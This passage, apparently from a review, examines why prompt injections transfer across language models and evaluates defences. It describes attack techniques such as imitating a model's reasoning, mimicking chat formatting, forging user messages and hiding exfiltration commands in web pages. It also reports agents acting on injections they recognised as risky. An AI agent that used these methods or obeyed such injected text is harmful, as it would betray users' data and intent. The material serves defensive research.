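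Shared understanding can explain why an injection can work on many models, but not why some capable models follow it and others don't. That difference must depend on something else, such as how developers train models to decide which instructions to obey.

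## Do injections transfer because models cannot tell who is speaking?

Injections transfer partly because models cannot reliably tell who is speaking. Models seem to judge who wrote a text more by how it sounds than by its role label, and injections that sound like the user succeed more often. If models from different developers have all learned to do this, one style of text should work on many of them. But this can't be the whole explanation, because models sometimes act on injections they have recognised as risky, and an injection's success can depend on the attacker's goal even when the style hardly changes.

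### Role probes

Developers use role labels to tell a model how much authority a text has. The model should treat a request labelled as the user's as a command, but the same words in a tool result only as information. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, argue that models don't reliably keep track of these labels. They call the resulting mistake role confusion, in which text that imitates a trusted role gains that role's authority.

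To measure this, Ye and colleagues built role probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a token's role from the model's representation of it. They trained the probes on passages of ordinary web text, putting each passage inside five different labels: system, user, assistant, tool, and the private reasoning that many models write before they answer. Because the passages were the same under every label, the probes could learn only the label's effect on the representation. Training on real conversations would not have worked, because the user's text there has both the user's label and the user's style, and a probe could learn either.

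For each token, a probe gives the probability of each role. The researchers call the user role's probability "Userness" and the reasoning role's probability "CoTness", after "chain of thought", the usual name for a model's reasoning.

The researchers first tried the probes on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, using a short conversation about growing tomatoes. The model's reasoning averaged 85% CoTness with the correct labels and 83% without any labels. When the researchers labelled the whole conversation as user text, the reasoning still averaged 85% CoTness and only 2% Userness. Since the probes had learned only the effect of labels, the style of the text must produce almost the same internal signal as a label does.

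A larger test resembled prompt injection more closely. The researchers relabelled 200 conversations as tool output and measured how four models represented the parts that users had written.

| Model | Userness with user label | Userness with tool label | Probability of tool role with tool label |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
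| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The tool label made little difference on any of the models, which come from three developers. Models' inability to tell who is speaking can explain transfer only if models from different developers share it.

It is less clear that Userness measures who the model identifies as the speaker. A user label also marks text that the model should act on, and most messages people send to chatbots are questions or requests. A high score could therefore mean that the model has detected a request, regardless of who made it.

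### Imitating the model's own reasoning

Models generally act on the conclusions of their own reasoning, so text that a model mistakes for its reasoning should have an especially strong influence on what it does. Ye and colleagues tested this with attacks that imitate a model's reasoning. On 313 harmful requests, six OpenAI models from 2025 complied 0% to 4% of the time with the plain requests or standard jailbreaks. With the imitated reasoning, they complied 60% of the time on average. The most resistant model complied 17% of the time, and several others complied over 80% of the time.

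Those attacks were jailbreaks, but the researchers also tested an agent that had to summarise a web page containing a hidden instruction to upload a file of secrets. The instruction alone worked 0% to 2% of the time, except on gpt-oss-20b, where it worked 26% of the time. Adding imitated reasoning raised the success rate to between 56% and 70%.

The jailbreak version also worked on models from three other developers, with success rates of 92% on GLM-4.6, 84% on Kimi K2 and 74% on MiniMax-M2. Ye and colleagues noticed that several model families reason in a similar style, so one set of style examples was enough for most models. This shared style could be a simple reason why attacks transfer. Fake reasoning was also among the top strategies against several model families in the 2026 competition.

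Two variations help explain why the imitation works. In the first, the researchers replaced the plausible justifications in the imitated reasoning with absurd ones, and the success rate barely changed (60%, compared with 63%). In the second, they kept the argument but rewrote it in ordinary prose. The success rate fell from 61% to 10%, and average CoTness fell from 79% to 29%. If success depended on the quality of the argument, the absurd justifications should have failed and the plausible ones should have worked in either style.

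Across 626 attempts in both styles, the success rate rose from 9% in the group with the lowest CoTness to 90% in the group with the highest. However, the rewriting may have changed more than the apparent speaker. The imitated reasoning was clipped and full of commands, and smoother prose might be less forceful regardless of who seems to have written it.

### Ordinary injections in agents

To test ordinary injections, the researchers put the same upload command in 212 templates that differed only in the surrounding text. Some templates included a statement that the command came from the user, some imitated chat formatting, and others gave no sign of who was speaking. The researchers made 1,000 attempts on an agent running gpt-oss-20b. The success rate rose from 2% where the command had the lowest Userness to 70% where it had the highest.

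Templates that named the user as the source had the highest Userness, so a plain statement about who is speaking can work much like a label. Userness also predicted success among templates that claimed the same source. The researchers estimated that a 10-point rise in Userness multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8.

The command never changed, so neither its content nor its fit with the user's task can explain the difference. But this result comes from one command, hidden in ten web pages and tested on one model.

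In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) adapted the probes to two newer open models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma 4 26B, to measure how much injected text resembled a system message. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen harmless text, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The score was 0.82 on Qwen and 0.80 on Gemma for successful attacks, and 0.63 on Qwen and 0.76 on Gemma for failed ones.

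So the link between perceived role and attack success isn't limited to the models Ye and colleagues studied. But a measure of how far the model's attention had shifted from the user's request did better, at 0.95 and 0.89 for successful attacks. Gupta and Tembey caution that differences in wording, length or type of attack could explain some of these results.

### Imitating the conversation format

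Attackers can also imitate the formatting that separates one speaker from another in a model's input. *ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2026) tested this on six open-weight models from 2024 and 2025, using three of AgentDojo's environments and InjecAgent, a simpler benchmark for agents that use tools. On AgentDojo, plain-text injections succeeded about 5% of the time on average, while injections that imitated the target model's own format succeeded about 32% of the time. On InjecAgent, the same change roughly tripled the success rate, from 15% to 46%.

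They then gave each model injections in the other models' formats. The middle row of this table averages the results across these 30 pairings of model and format.

| Injection | AgentDojo | InjecAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 5% | 15% |
| Another model's format | 9% | 11% |
| Target's own format | 32% | 46% |

Most of the advantage disappeared when the imitated format didn't match the target model's own. On InjecAgent, a foreign format worked less well on average than no format. Results varied a lot, however. On AgentDojo, Qwen3 followed 47% of the injections in Kimi K2's format, which is similar to its own, while GLM-4.5 followed at most about 3% in any foreign format. Chang, Jun and Lee found that success generally rose with the similarity between the two formats.

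Injections written in the format of a developer's open model sometimes worked on its closed model too. On AgentDojo, using that format raised the attack success rate from 6% to 40% on GPT-4o and from 8% to 37% on Grok 3, but only from 8% to 10% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These results support the role account's claim that text gains authority when it seems to come from a more trusted speaker. They complicate its claim that labels have almost no effect on models, because imitating the right labels should then help less than it does. It seems that a real tool label does little to reduce the authority of text that sounds like a user, but an imitated user label can still increase it.

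The results also suggest that an injection imitating a user's style should transfer to more models than one imitating a model's formatting. People phrase requests in much the same way whichever model they are writing to, but formatting differs between developers, so an imitation of it works best on models closely related to the target.

### Does changing the role signal stop attacks?

If role confusion makes injections succeed, correcting the model's internal representation of role should make them fail. *Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tests something close to this by editing models' representations as the models run, mainly in Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model from 2024.

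They define role differently from Ye and colleagues, by whether the user's request makes a command something to carry out or merely text to process. For example, a user might ask a model to calculate a sum or to summarise a note that contains it. The researchers calculated a direction from "data" towards "instruction" by subtracting one average representation from another, much as Ball and colleagues did to find a model's refusal direction.

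They made other directions from AgentDojo runs, by subtracting the average representation in runs where the agent resisted an injection from the average in runs where it was hijacked. They then edited new runs as follows:

h ← h − λ · max(0, h·d − μ) · d

Here h is the representation just before the agent's next action, d is the direction, μ is how far harmless prompts usually extend along d, and λ sets the strength of the edit. The edit pushes h back along d only when h extends further than μ.

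The table shows the attack success rate in 240 runs per environment.

| Direction used for the edit | Slack | Workspace |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6% | 31.2% |
| Instruction versus data | 33.8% | – |
| Random | 34.2% | – |
| Hijacked versus resisted, same environment | 21.2% | 18.8% |
| Hijacked versus resisted, other environment | 32.2% | 30.5% |

The role direction did no better than a random one. Yet readings along that direction distinguished hijacked runs from resisted ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.84 at one layer. A role signal can therefore accompany successful attacks without being a useful place to stop them. This weakens the case for a causal link in Ye and colleagues' agent test, where Userness predicted attack success but nobody edited it directly.

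The failure on Slack doesn't refute the role account, though. The role direction came from short artificial prompts, and it reduced the success rate of attacks of that kind from 46% to 26%. It may have failed on Slack only because directions transfer poorly from one setting to another. A fairer test would put identical AgentDojo passages under user and tool labels, calculate a direction from those, and use it in the same environment.

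Poor transfer was certainly a problem for the other directions. Within an environment, a direction based on three types of attack kept 70% to 75% of its effect on a fourth type. In the other environment, directions lost nearly all their effect. (Yu and colleagues calculated the directions for that test slightly differently, but they worked about as well as the others at home.)

CAISI's attacks, by contrast, worked in several AgentDojo environments, though on a different model. An attack that works in two environments may change the model's internal state differently in each. The directions may also partly reflect what attackers wanted the agent to do, which differs between Slack and Workspace. In either case, an internal warning sign found in one environment may not be useful in another.

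### Do models follow instructions wherever they appear?

A simpler explanation is that developers train models to follow instructions, and the models do so wherever the instructions appear. A model could correctly identify a command as part of a web page and still carry it out. Since nearly all developers train for instruction following, this would also explain why injections transfer.

Ye and colleagues cite earlier studies in which moving instructions from one role to another often did not change the model's output. This result fits both explanations, because the model may have misidentified the role or may have identified it correctly and ignored it.

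Some evidence does point to obedience. Gupta and Tembey describe an experiment by Dong and colleagues that covered 634 turns in which Qwen3-8B had encountered an injection and a probe had detected it. In 47% of these turns, the model explicitly recognised the risk and still took an action that did nothing to protect the user. Failure to notice the danger can't explain those cases, but in some of them the model may still have wrongly attributed the risky command to the user.

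*IterInject* (2026) compared successful and failed injections inside Qwen3.5-27B, using 90 AgentDojo cases. The model's representations of the two groups were nearly identical (cosine similarity above 0.95), but successful injections drew much more attention in a few parts of the model. *IterInject* concludes that an injection competes with the user's request for attention and takes over the model's ordinary process for following instructions. But the similarity is weak evidence against role confusion, because a small difference can have a large effect. For example, Yu and colleagues cut the success of injections by more than a third by editing a single direction in a model's representations.

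Agents can also take actions the user hasn't authorised when nothing in their input is disguised. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, gave agents emails in which a colleague made two requests. The user had authorised the first, an internal task such as updating a tracker, but not the second, a message to someone outside the organisation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent the outside message in 6% of scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and GPT-5.2 in 65%. When the user added that external messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. The agents apparently needed clearer information about what the user allowed, which correct labels for who was speaking would not have provided on their own.

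Instruction following can't be a complete explanation either. In Ye and colleagues' agent test, the same command succeeded 2% or 70% of the time depending on the text around it. Which instructions a model follows may well depend on who appears to be speaking.

### Persuasion and false context

Persuasion may also explain why injections transfer. In TRAP, for example, appeals to consistency worked well across models. ChatInject allows a rough comparison between persuasion and imitation, because Chang, Jun and Lee also hid their requests in invented conversations that gradually made the attacker's goal seem reasonable. The table shows average attack success on the six open models.

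| Benchmark | Order, plain text | Persuasive conversation, plain text | Order, target's format | Persuasive conversation, target's format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 5% | 20% | 32% | 39% |
| InjecAgent | 15% | 8% | 46% | 52% |

In both benchmarks, the format increased the attacks' success more than the persuasion did, and on InjecAgent persuasion in plain text worked less well than a bare order. The comparison probably overstates the effect of persuasion, because the plain-text conversations also named their speakers and so partly imitated the format.

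Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian offer a broader account, in which injections work by misleading the agent about its situation. In their example, an email asks for a travel refund and says that the head of department has approved it. The agent may know exactly who sent the email and still be wrong about the approval. On this account, the sender's identity is only one of several facts that an attacker could falsify.

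In a test of this, an attacking program wrote emails to an assistant whose user had asked only for a summary. The program had up to 45 tries per scenario to make the assistant send a reply. It succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios on Claude Sonnet 4.6, while the original emails had succeeded in under 1%. The best emails were then used unchanged on other models, where they succeeded 93% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro, 89% on GPT-5.2 and 63% on GPT-5.4. This is unusually strong transfer for fixed texts.

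The most common trick was to forge an earlier message from the user, so the result supports the role account at least as well as the broader one. In one example the researchers examine, Claude reasoned as if the user had really said what was in the forged message. But a human assistant could make the same mistake. Believing a forged quotation isn't quite the same as overlooking a label, and better labels wouldn't necessarily prevent it.

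When the researchers told the program to rely on arguments and not forge anything, it rarely succeeded on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It succeeded 79% of the time on GPT-5.2, although there the program sometimes broke the rule. Models therefore seem to differ more in their weakness to arguments than in their weakness to forged user messages.

*Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) also suggests that persuasion and injection exploit different weaknesses. It tested agents in manipulative conversations, with and without an added injection. The injection raised GPT-5.4's score on one measure of vulnerability from 18% to 69%, but lowered Claude Opus 4.6's from 35% to 16%, apparently because spotting the injection made the model more cautious. If injection were just another form of persuasion, the two models should have reacted more similarly.

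### Requests that fit the task

The attacker's goal also matters, regardless of who seems to be giving the instruction. In *On Task, Off Track*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, with single plain instructions that did not try to imitate a trusted speaker. The outcome the attacker wanted was either close to the user's request, such as scheduling the requested payment for the wrong amount, or unrelated to it, such as changing the user's password.

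The attacker had three tries per case. On tasks such as answering questions and summarising documents, instructions that aimed at a slightly wrong answer succeeded 9 to 36 percentage points more often than unrelated ones, depending on the model. In agent tasks, every model was also more vulnerable to the closely related goals.

Role confusion doesn't obviously predict this, because both sets of instructions were plain orders. Their wording did differ, since a language model wrote the related instructions for each task while the unrelated ones came from existing benchmarks. A more mundane explanation is that a slightly wrong answer is close to what the model would have produced anyway, so the injection has less to change. Gong and colleagues confirmed that a model trained to resist injections assigned much higher probability to the related outcomes than to the unrelated ones, even with no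 injection present.

Real attacks often combine these methods. *MetaPI* (2026) describes successful injections that impersonated a trusted person and others that presented the attacker's request as a correction or a routine requirement of the task, but it doesn't report how common each was. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, some injections that succeeded against GPT-5 presented the attacker's action as a step the agent had to complete before finishing the user's task. If the agent accepts that the step is necessary, such an injection doesn't need to impersonate anyone.

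### How to tell the explanations apart

Ye and colleagues changed the apparent speaker while keeping the command fixed, whereas Gong and colleagues changed the goal and kept the style roughly fixed. Both changes mattered, but they were tested in separate experiments on different models. Researchers could vary the two together by taking requests with goals that fit the task and goals that don't, writing each in both a user's style and the style of an ordinary document, and measuring Userness for every version.

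If role confusion is the main cause, injections with the same Userness should succeed about equally often, regardless of how well they fit the task. If fit matters most, requests that fit the task well should succeed even when the model represents them as tool output. If models follow instructions wherever they appear, changing Userness or fit should have little effect as long as the text is clearly an instruction.

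Researchers need to look at individual failures to tell whether an agent mistook an injection for the user's request or knew its source and obeyed anyway. They could stop the agent just before it acts and ask who made the request. The agent has confused the roles if it names the user, but not if it correctly names the web page and then goes ahead. Models' accounts of their own behaviour can be unreliable, so it would be best to check the answers against role probes.

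None of these tests would show that role confusion makes injections *transfer*. For that, researchers would need to measure Userness and success for the same injections on many models. If role confusion does cause transfer, two models that mistake the same texts for the user's words should be vulnerable to more of the same injections than the overall injection success rates on each model predict. Chang, Jun and Lee found that similar formats transfer better, which is a step in this direction, but their finding concerns formatting, and Ye and colleagues ran their agent test of Userness on only one model.

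## Does a defence that works against one set of attacks work elsewhere?

A defence that stops one set of attacks often fails elsewhere. It may not work with tools, tasks and documents that its designers never tested it on, or against an attacker who writes new injections to get past it instead of reusing known ones.

Training a model to ignore instructions in data has worked fairly well in new environments, but it has not held up against determined attackers. Limits built into the software around the model depend less on what the attacker writes, but developers have to rework them for each environment, and they can make the agent much less useful.

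### Training the model to rank its sources

If models follow injections partly because they can't tell where instructions come from, one defence is to train them to prioritise instructions by source. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI proposed this in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, ranking the system message above the user and the user above tool results. They trained models on examples in which these sources conflict and reported much greater robustness, even to types of attack absent from the training data.

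Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule exactly. Let B be the set of responses the model may still give, and C the set that satisfies the next source's instructions. The model goes through the sources from the highest rank to the lowest, and updates B each time:

new B = B ∩ C if any response is in both sets; otherwise B stays the same

An agent should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it is compatible with every higher-ranked one. Read literally, this rule leaves a gap. A user who asks for a summary of an inbox hasn't forbidden the agent to forward a message, so an injected instruction to forward one doesn't conflict with the request. To close the gap, the agent needs a higher-ranked instruction to do only what the user asked.

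Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on simple text exercises that a program could grade, such as keeping a PIN secret while an attacking model tried to extract it. The model's average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Its robustness against people who could adapt their attacks rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. It also reached the top score on one of OpenAI's internal tests of fixed injections against agents, so the training carried over to a different kind of task.

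Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, use a stricter rule, in which the model should ignore every instruction in untrusted data. The developer puts outside content in a separate input role. Each training example begins with an ordinary request and some data, such as a request for a recipe and the name of a dish. The researchers insert an unrelated question into the data, and train the model to prefer an answer to the original request (y₁) over an answer to the inserted question (y₂). Training minimises this loss:

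−log σ( β · log[π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)] − β · log[π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x)] )

Here x is the whole input, π(y|x) is the probability the model gives to an answer y, and π₀ is the same probability before training. σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets the scale. The loss falls as the right answer becomes more likely than it was before training and the wrong answer becomes less likely.

An earlier version, SecAlign, always put the inserted question at the end of the data, and models learned to ignore whatever came last, which in an agent's input is sometimes the user's own request. A version of Llama 3.3 70B trained this way completed only 15.5% of AgentDojo's user tasks when nobody was attacking, compared with 59.8% before training. A version trained with about half of the questions at the start completed 84.5%. Attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time on both trained versions, so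 a test of security alone would have missed the problem.

Meta-SecAlign's training data contained no agent tasks, yet the defence worked on several kinds of agent. The last two rows of this table come from *INFUSE*, in which agents do long technical jobs, such as debugging and deployment, by running one shell command at a time.

| Test | Model | Attack success before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|
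| InjecAgent | Llama 3.3 70B | 53.8% | 0.5% |
| AgentDojo | Llama 3.3 70B | 14.7% | 1.9% |
| WASP (web browsing; agent starts to follow the injection) | Llama 3.3 70B | 20.2% | 1.2% |
| INFUSE | Llama 3.3 70B | 29.6% | 7.8% |
| INFUSE | Llama 3.1 8B | 25.8% | 11.5% |

The defence did much worse when the attacker changed. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr tested the 70B model on some of AgentDojo's hardest tasks. Five handwritten templates never worked, and a sixth worked 3.12% of the time. AutoInject, their trained attacker, succeeded 21.88% of the time. The environment was the same, so the difference must come from the attacker. Both percentages are multiples of 1/32, which suggests a small sample. With 32 cases, AutoInject's true success rate could be from about 11% to 39%.

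*SecPO* (2026) describes a newer training method that also uses no agent data. When Qwen3.6-27B was trained with it, none of the fixed attacks in AgentDojo or AgentDyn succeeded, compared with 2.2% and 4.8% for Meta-SecAlign. In one example, the user wanted a medical diagnosis and the attacker wanted the model to give a plausible but wrong one. The Meta-SecAlign model gave the wrong diagnosis, while the SecPO model gave the right one. This is only one case, but the attacker's goal was closely related to the user's, and Gong and colleagues found models most vulnerable to that kind of injection.

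### When more training attacks produced a weaker defence

Developers can also run an automated attacker against a model, keep all the injections that work, and train the model to resist them. In November 2026, Zorz reported in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* on a study in which a larger collection of injections mostly did not make a better defence.

The study, *PIPETTE* by He, Wang and colleagues (2026), compared two attacking programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, in three steps:

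1. Each program attacked two small open models on the AgentDyn benchmark, learning from its results as it went.
2. The researchers trained each model on the injections that had worked against it. One method, supervised fine-tuning, taught the model to act as it had on the same task with no injection. The other, reinforcement learning, rewarded it for finishing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's.
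3. They tried three other attacks on the trained models, using 40 AgentDojo cases, and recorded the highest of the three success rates.

Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once in 68.75% of the training cases and collected 7,132 injections. RL-Hammer succeeded in 33.39% of cases and collected 4,282 injections. The table shows how often the most successful of the three new attacks then succeeded against the trained models. The last column shows the results for PIPETTE-Red, a third program, which the researchers built.

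| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | On PISmith's | On PIPETTE-Red's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith's larger collection produced a weaker defence than RL-Hammer's in three of the four comparisons. But with only 40 cases, three of the four differences were just one or two cases. The gap in the first row was larger, at 19 hijacked cases against 11, but it falls just short of statistical significance if we treat the two results as independent. On Llama, the two collections were nearly the same size (1,783 and 1,671), so those rows provide little evidence about the effect of size. Each comparison is also between two trained models, so the results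 are not evidence that training made a model easier to hijack than it would have been without that training.

He and colleagues think PISmith's collection consisted mostly of rewordings of a few strategies. To check, they had a language model describe how each successful injection redirected the agent, leaving out details such as account numbers, and reduced the descriptions to a short list of basic strategies. A second model scored, from 0 to 1, how well the list explained attacks from ChatInject, which neither PISmith nor RL-Hammer had seen. If a program kept finding new strategies, its score should have kept rising. RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20 on Qwen and 0.35 on Llama, while PISmith's stalled or fell after the second of nine measurements.

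Both programs encouraged variety, but they measured it by differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had already reported that the program could satisfy such measures by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

PIPETTE-Red gets an extra reward when a successful attack uses a strategy new to its collection. Its scores reached about 0.60 and 0.77, and its attacks made the best training data in all four comparisons. Its collections were also the largest, at 8,299 and 2,112 injections, so size does no harm in itself. The explanation is still a hypothesis, as He and colleagues say. A more direct test would train models on equal numbers of attacks and vary only the number of strategies those attacks use.

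The study trained on AgentDyn and tested on AgentDojo with different attacks, so both the environment and the attacker changed. We therefore can't tell which change caused the remaining failures. Running the training attackers on AgentDojo and the new attacks on AgentDyn would separate the two effects.

The researchers also tested their complete defence, which combines PIPETTE-Red's attacks with a training method that checks whether each action serves the user's request. Two search programs, with about 250 tries per case, succeeded at most 10% of the time on three models. One of these programs had succeeded 92.5% of the time on gpt-oss-20b without the defence. Both programs ran on a small 4B model and had no instructions for dealing with this defence, so a better-equipped attacker would probably succeed more often.

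### Detectors

A detector is a separate model that checks outside content for injections before the agent reads it. The software removes or blocks anything the detector flags. Developers can add a detector without retraining the agent, but the detector has to recognise injections in material that may look nothing like its training examples.

*INFUSE* tested two detectors and three other defences against 20 attacks, using five models and up to ten tasks on which agents had been especially vulnerable.

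| Defence | Average attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 58.2% |
| Llama Guard (detector) | 44.0% |
| Qwen Guard (detector) | 43.8% |
| Rewording outside content | 41.9% |
| Labelling outside content | 25.7% |
| Repeated warnings to the agent | 14.3% |

Llama Guard and Qwen Guard are safety classifiers for chat, so they may miss requests that don't look harmful, as Willison warned about filters trained on jailbreaks. Many of the attacks in *INFUSE* ask for dull technical changes, such as a lower version number in a project file. The researchers tried only one way of presenting the content to the detectors, and another might work better. The true attack success rates may also be higher than the table shows, because the language model that judged the runs missed 24 of 60 that people labelled as hijacked, though that sample contained extra cases on which automatic judges had disagreed.

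How well detectors built for prompt injection work also depends on the attack. He et al. tested one of them, PromptGuard, with Qwen3-4B on AgentDojo. Two of the benchmark's attack templates never succeeded, but a third succeeded 31% of the time, compared with 42% with no defence. The model and environment were the same and the third template was old and public, so switching to another known attack was enough to get past the detector.

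Another detector, PIGuard, looked much better in that test. Attacks succeeded 3.3% of the time on average, and the agent completed slightly more unattacked tasks with the detector than without it (63.9% compared with 61.9%). But AgentDojo's documents rarely contain legitimate instructions, so a detector that flags almost any instruction will seem accurate there.

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark to expose this problem. Every task requires the agent to follow a helpful third-party instruction, such as a checkout page's request to log in first. PIGuard and a similar detector, ProtectAI, often failed to distinguish these instructions from injections, and the agent completed almost no tasks. The agent ran on GPT-4o, a different model from the one in He and colleagues' test, but the model is unlikely to be the main reason for the low completion rate, since the detectors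 were removing text that the agent needed.

A correct detection can also make the agent fail the user's task if the software discards the whole document instead of only the injection. In tests by He and colleagues, Qwen3-4B under attack completed 44.5% of user tasks with no defence and 25.5% with PromptGuard.

### Warnings in the prompt

The easiest defence is to tell the agent not to follow instructions in outside content. The most effective version in *INFUSE* put the user's task in brackets, told the agent to follow nothing else, and repeated the reminder after every result. It cut average attack success from 58.2% to 14.3%, a much larger drop than either detector achieved.

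The warnings' effect on usefulness varied by model. With them, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite completed 42.4 percentage points more of its tasks and GPT-4o-mini 8.6 points more, but Gemma 3 12B completed 16.9 points fewer. A warning can help an agent by keeping it from being distracted, or hurt it by making it ignore information it needs. Some of the variation may also be due to differences in the tasks tested. For four of the five models, the researchers tested warnings on only seven of the ten tasks, while most of the undefended runs covered all ten.

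In *INFUSE*, labels marking where outside content begins and ends cut attack success from 58.2% to 25.7%. He and colleagues tested a similar method, spotlighting, with Qwen3-4B on AgentDojo, and it lowered attack success only from 33.3% to 29.1%. Against ChatInject's attacks, which imitate the conversation format, it made almost no difference (45.7% compared with 46.2%). The two studies used different models, attacks and labels, so we can't say which of these mattered most. But a developer relying on the first study would have expected far more protection than the second found.

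Rewording outside content to remove its commanding tone was even less reliable. In *INFUSE*, it lowered the average attack success rate, but attacks became slightly more successful against GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B.

### Attackers who adapt

Most of these tests of detectors and warnings used fixed attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), the paper Willison summarised, tested 12 defences against adaptive attacks, which are harder to stop. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates close to zero. The table shows the results for eight of the 12 defences.

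| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks outside content | Over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after outside content | Over 95% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model | 96% |
| ProtectAI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Detect injections | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Detects injections | 71% |
| MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

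The other four defences did no better. StruQ, an earlier training defence, and Data Sentinel, another detector, failed in every case tested. The remaining two were jailbreak defences, and attacks succeeded against them at least 96% of the time.

The researchers tested spotlighting, sandwiching and Meta-SecAlign in AgentDojo, the same environment where fixed attacks had succeeded only 1% or 2% of the time, so a change of environment can't explain the rise in success rate from 2% to over 90%. A low success rate for fixed attacks is evidently a very poor guide to what a determined attacker can do.

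The percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues used different benchmarks for some of them and chose the attack they thought most likely to beat each one. They also assumed that attackers have plenty of computing power. The attacker's effort seems to matter a great deal. AutoInject, limited to 260 tries per case, beat Meta-SecAlign 21.88% of the time on a set of hard tasks, while Nasr and colleagues' search reached 96% on AgentDojo. An attacker who plants text on a web page and never sees the result is in a much weaker position. Nasr and colleagues think detectors are worth having against unsophisticated attacks.

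People were better attackers than the automated search. In a competition with more than 500 participants, at least one person succeeded in each scenario of a selected subset, while the search succeeded in 69%. A defence that stops an automated attacker may therefore fail against a person.

### Limits in the surrounding software

All 12 of those defences rely on a model to resist or recognise an injection. Another approach is to restrict what the agent can do, so that an injection causes little harm even if it fools a model completely.

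CaMeL, a 2025 design by Edoardo Debenedetti and others, splits the agent's work between two models. The first receives only the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. The second reads the outside content and extracts the values the plan needs, but has no tools. Ordinary software then runs the plan. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes how this software checks each tool call against a policy that depends on where the data came from.

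Suppose a user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The plan is to read the file, extract the amount and the account number, and send the payment. Text in the file can't add a step that emails the user's documents to a stranger, because the plan is complete before any model reads the file. This is the only guarantee among these defences that doesn't depend on a model's judgement, so it holds even if the injection misleads the second model, however it is worded.

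The guarantee covers the steps of the plan but not the values that go into it. An attacker who can edit the bill can change the account number, and the agent will pay the wrong person while following its fixed plan. A policy could forbid payments to any account number that comes from an outside file, but then the agent couldn't pay legitimate bills either. Someone has to decide which payees are acceptable, and that will differ between a household, a shop and a hospital. A new deployment can therefore reuse the separation between planning and reading, but it needs its own policies.

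CaMeL belongs to a wider family of defences. *INFUSE* cites a 2025 catalogue of design patterns by Luca Beurer-Kellner and colleagues. The patterns include fixing a plan before execution and keeping untrusted content away from the parts of the agent that decide what to do. AgentDojo's tool filter, which removes tools the user's task doesn't need, is a simpler, related defence.

On AgentDojo, limits of this kind work well and only modestly reduce the number of tasks completed. In He and colleagues' tests with five fixed attacks, the average attack success rate under CaMeL was 1.7% on Qwen3-4B and 1.3% on Llama 3.1 8B. Without an attack, Qwen completed 57.7% of its tasks with CaMeL and 61.9% with no defence, while Llama did about as well with CaMeL as without it. Under attack, Qwen completed 37.1% with CaMeL and 44.5% with no defence.

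#### When the agent can't plan ahead

AgentDojo favours defences that make the agent follow a fixed plan. By Li and colleagues' count, only 6 of its 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan as it learns more. All 60 tasks in AgentDyn do, and they take about seven steps on average, twice as many as AgentDojo's. CaMeL, the tool filter and another planning defence called DRIFT all made the agent much less useful on AgentDyn. An agent that must stick to its first plan can't follow a legitimate instruction it discovers halfway through.

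This drawback follows from the guarantee. An agent whose plan can't change in response to outside content will fail at any task that depends on what it finds, but if outside content can change the plan, an attacker may be able to change it too. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr also argue that fixing the plan removes the flexibility that makes agents useful.

Progent gives the agent a list of permitted actions and updates it as the agent works. In AgentDyn, Li and colleagues found that accurate permissions were hard to write for a larger set of tools, so the agent completed far fewer tasks.

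#### Moving the limits to a shell

The agent in *INFUSE* has only one tool, a shell that can run almost any command. The researchers adapted Progent's permissions to individual commands. They also built a simplified defence that keeps CaMeL's idea of a policy based only on the user's request but leaves out its planning program and second model.

| Model | No defence | CaMeL-style policy | Progent |
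|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 27.3% | 31.5% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 32.7% | 31.9% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.5% | 43.0% | 43.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.5% | 55.2% | 63.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 9.2% | 27.1% |

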